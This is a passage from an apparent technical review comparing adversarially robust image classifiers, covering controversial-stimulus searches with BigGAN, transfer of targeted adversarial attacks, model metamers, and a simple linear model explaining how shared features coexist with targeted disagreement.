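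On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the search found images that two robust models classified differently, which would be impossible if the models assigned exactly the same regions of image space to each class. The search covered nine MNIST models and seven CIFAR-10 models, with two adversarially trained networks in each group. For every pair of MNIST models, it found an image that one model classified as a 7 and the other as a 3. For every pair of CIFAR-10 models, it found an image that one classified as a cat and the other as a horse. The two robust CIFAR-10 models were both ResNet-50s, one trained against L∞ changes and the other against L2 changes, so a difference in architecture can't explain their disagreement.

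Golan and colleagues also asked people to rate how likely each image was to contain each class. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the three ordinary networks predicted these ratings better than the two robust ones did, with average correlations of 0.80 to 0.89, compared with 0.62 and 0.70. On controversial images, the robust networks did better, with correlations of 0.34 for both, compared with 0.16 to 0.21 for the ordinary networks.

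When both models are robust, searching pixel by pixel often produces images that show nothing people can recognise. A classifier trained to tell cats from horses has not learned to tell either from a meaningless pattern, so its prediction on such a pattern is weak evidence of where it puts the boundary between the two animals.

### A search among generated pictures

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoid this problem by searching among the pictures that an image generator can produce. They tested four robust ImageNet models, all trained at an L∞ limit of 4/255: two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, which the 2025 comparison by Klabunde and colleagues did not include. The robust accuracies below are for AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, at the same limit.

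| Model | Type | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The generator was BigGAN, a network trained on ImageNet that turns a list of random numbers and a class label into a picture. The label can also be a mixture of classes.

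1. Choose two models and give each a different target class, such as "lion" for ResNet-101 and "golden retriever" for Swin-L.
2. Draw 22 candidate inputs for the generator. Each contains 128 numbers that determine the appearance of the picture and two that set the mixture of the target classes.
3. Generate the 22 pictures and run both models on them.
4. Calculate the loss for each picture from the probabilities that the models give to their own targets:

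$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p_A(y_A\mid x)-\log p_B(y_B\mid x)$$

5. Shift the distribution of candidates towards those with the lowest loss, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

The loss is about 0.2 if both probabilities are 90%, but about 4.6 if one is 99% and the other 1%. A picture that works on only one model therefore has a high loss. The method uses no gradients, so misleading gradients can't make a model appear to resist the search.

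Reznik and colleagues used four animal classes (lion, golden retriever, tailed frog and indigo bird) and four vehicle classes (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). These eight classes form 56 ordered pairs, and the four models form six pairs, which makes 336 combinations. They ran eight searches for each combination and kept the three pictures with the highest controversiality scores, 1,008 in total. The planned searches produced 991 of these and extra searches produced the other 17, so every pair of models disagreed about every pair of classes.

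Two models "disagreed" on a picture here if each gave its own target class a higher probability than the other model's target, whatever it gave the remaining 998 classes. A model that gave "lion" 10% and "golden retriever" 0.1% would count as strongly favouring "lion", even if its top class was "tiger" at 80%. The search rewards high probabilities for the targets, which makes such cases less likely, but the result doesn't show that the two models' top classes differed for every picture.

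### People did not side with any of the models

Sixty people then chose between the two target classes for these pictures. Each person judged 168 pictures, and ten people judged each one. The table shows how often each model's preference matched a person's choice on the pictures made to target that model.

| Model | Match with people's choices | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 47.3–55.3% |
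| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | 46.7–54.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% | 45.3–53.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% | 44.5–52.4% |

A person's choice matched the majority vote of the other nine people who saw the picture 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people were not guessing. The models stayed near 50% even on the pictures that all ten people classified alike and on the choices that people marked as certain.

The average over the four models had to be about 50%, because two models made opposite choices on every picture and each human answer therefore matched exactly one of them. The experiment could still have shown that people agree with one model more than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the models, that model matched 85.5% to 87.9% of their answers on its own pictures, while the other three would have averaged about 38%. In the real experiment, people sided with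 each model about equally often.

On a finer measure that also uses the confidence of the people and the models, the two convolutional networks showed weak agreement, scoring 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. The two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

When a model judged pictures made to separate two other models, it matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Much of its mismatch with people on pictures made to separate it from another model therefore came from its own peculiarities, which the search had exploited.

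### Seventeen other robust models

Reznik and colleagues also tested the pictures on 17 networks that played no part in making them. These came from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, and excluded close relatives of the four original networks. On average, two of these models chose the same class, out of the two target classes, for 67.2% of pictures, where chance is 50%. Two people made the same choice 81.3% of the time.

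After correction for chance, these rates give kappas of about 0.34 for the models and 0.63 for people, so the models agreed with one another more than chance would predict, but much less than people did. The models also agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as with one another. If robust training had led them all to one solution that people do not share, they should have agreed with one another more than with people.

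This argument is weaker because every picture had to make two robust models disagree, so the set probably contains few of the features that all robust models use in the same way. Generated pictures chosen without that requirement would probably have produced higher agreement among the 17 models. Without that comparison, 67.2% isn't a reliable general estimate of how often robust models agree.

Models with higher robust accuracy did not match people significantly more closely, and neither did larger models or those with higher clean accuracy. The six rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. With only 17 models, a correlation would need to be nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, even without correcting for multiple tests, so these results don't rule out a modest relationship.

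### How far the result reaches

The experiment shows that robust models can have different decision boundaries away from natural photographs. Adversarial training at an L∞ limit of 4/255 constrains a model only near its training images, and the generator could produce images outside those neighbourhoods. The disagreements are therefore consistent with the models' robustness.

A single search could examine up to 11,000 pictures, and all the planned searches together could examine nearly 30 million. Finding a disagreement this way proves that one exists, but doesn't show whether the regions of disagreement are large or tiny. Klabunde and colleagues' agreement rates on unaltered test images are much better evidence of how often robust models disagree in ordinary use.

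The experiment also cannot show whether robustness causes the disagreement, because all 21 models were adversarially trained and the four that the search targeted had the same ε. Ordinary versions of the same networks might have disagreed more, less, or about as much. Reznik and colleagues had only one trained copy of each model, so they could not separate the effects of architecture and random starting weights. ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule than the other three targeted models, and the 17 additional models varied in their adversarial training method, pretraining and data. The adversarial training method alone can change which features a robust network uses, as the earlier comparison of standard adversarial training with TRADES and MART showed.

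### Attacks that carry over to other models

Other constructed images show that robust models have much in common with other networks. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, made adversarial examples using one network and tested them on others. The attacks were targeted, so each had to make a model choose one particular wrong class out of 1,000. When a targeted attack works on both networks, they probably respond to similar information and use it in a similar way, whereas an attack that only has to cause some error can succeed on two networks for different reasons.

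All the attacks were generated using ResNet-50s that differed only in the ε used to train them. Each attack could change an image by at most 16/255 in L∞ norm. The table shows how often the attacks made four ordinary models predict the intended class. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, not to sort them into ImageNet classes.

| Model under attack | Attack made with ε = 0 | Attack made with ε = 0.1 | Attack made with ε = 1 |
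|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Attacks made with a slightly robust network transferred much better, even to transformers. For the convolutional networks, success peaked near ε = 0.1 and then fell. Springer and colleagues suggest that a more robust network doesn't use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks rely on, so attacks made with it don't alter those features.

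They found a similar pattern in the representations. Using a restricted form of image inversion, they changed pictures by at most 16/255 so that a ResNet-50 represented them like an unrelated target picture. They then measured how similar another network's representations of the altered picture and the target were. For VGG-16, the cosine similarity was 0.33 when the ResNet-50 was ordinary, 0.53 when it was robustly trained at ε = 0.1, and 0.33 again at ε = 5. By this measure, a highly robust network is no more similar to an ordinary network than two ordinary networks are to each other.

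Those comparisons all test whether a robust network resembles an ordinary one. Springer and colleagues attacked networks trained at ε = 3. Attacks made with ordinary networks failed, but attacks succeeded substantially more often as the network used to make them became more robust. This is evidence that robust networks respond to some of the same features as each other. It is weaker evidence about unaltered photographs, because the attacks could change every colour value by up to 16/255. That allows an L2 change of up to about 24, eight times the size those networks were trained to resist. As with inverted images, the changes may be visible enough for many classifiers to respond to them.

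### Images matched to one model's representation

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested for shared features by adjusting random noise until it produced nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen layer of a network. They call the resulting image a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. They then checked whether people and other networks assigned the metamer to the same class as the original photograph.

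Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. They did significantly better with metamers from adversarially trained ResNet-50s, and so did people. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not produce the same benefit for human recognition. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some of the invariances peculiar to a single network. If it had replaced them with new ones, other networks would not have recognised the images any better.

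Despite this improvement, people still found late-layer metamers harder to recognise than natural photographs in every model. Across 25 adversarially trained vision models, the correlation between robustness and how recognisable the metamers were was positive (0.31) but not significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, were about equally robust without adversarial training, but people recognised one network's metamers much more easily than the other's. Robust accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many peculiarities a network retains.

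The result shows that robust networks' features are more widely shared, but it doesn't directly measure how similar two robust networks are, because most of the networks that classified the metamers had no adversarial training. The earlier experiments on shared invariances did compare robust networks with each other, on CIFAR-10.

### Shared features and targeted disagreement together

These results are compatible because the procedures test different kinds of image changes. For an attack or metamer, the experimenter changes an image in ways that affect one model, then checks whether another model responds too. For controversial stimuli, the experimenter searches for changes that affect the two models differently. Networks that share most of their features can therefore respond alike to attacks and metamers but still disagree on controversial stimuli.

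A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose two models choose between "lion" and "retriever", and each chooses "lion" if its score for that class is higher. The differences between their two scores are

$$m_1=3s+t_1,\qquad m_2=3s+t_2$$

Here $s$ is evidence that both models use, while $t_1$ and $t_2$ are each used by only one model. Suppose that on ordinary images all three follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The two models then choose the same class about 86% of the time.

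An attacker who wants to raise $m_1$ as efficiently as possible will mostly change $s$, because it has the largest weight. If the attacker can move the three values by a total distance of 2, $m_1$ rises by 6.3 and $m_2$ by 5.7, so 90% of the effect carries over to the other model. But a search for images that the models classify differently can set $s=0$, $t_1=5$ and $t_2=-5$. The models then give opposite answers, each with more than 99% confidence. Fewer than one in ten trillion ordinary images would have values of $t_1$ and $t_2$ at least this extreme, so no test set would contain one.

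The same calculation can account for much of what Reznik and colleagues observed. If the search had removed all the shared evidence, other models' predictions would have depended only on their own peculiarities, and the models would have agreed with each other 50% of the time. But suppose a picture keeps a little evidence for "lion", with $s=0.27$. The search can still make the second targeted model predict "retriever" by pushing $t_2$ slightly lower. A model that the search did not target would predict "lion" 79% of the time, and two such models would agree on about 67% of pictures, close to the observed rate. If the remaining evidence favours each targeted model's class equally often, people who respond to it will agree with each targeted model on about half the pictures.

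Real networks are not linear and share more than one kind of evidence, so the close match in the numbers shows only that the explanation is possible. The explanation does fit the finding that models agreed with people much more often on pictures made to target other models. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) provides related evidence from the opposite procedure, matching one image to the late layers of several networks at once so that it could not depend on the peculiarities of any one network. The metamers of single networks were unrecognisable, but those matched to groups of convolutional networks, both ordinary and robust, could look natural and recognisable.
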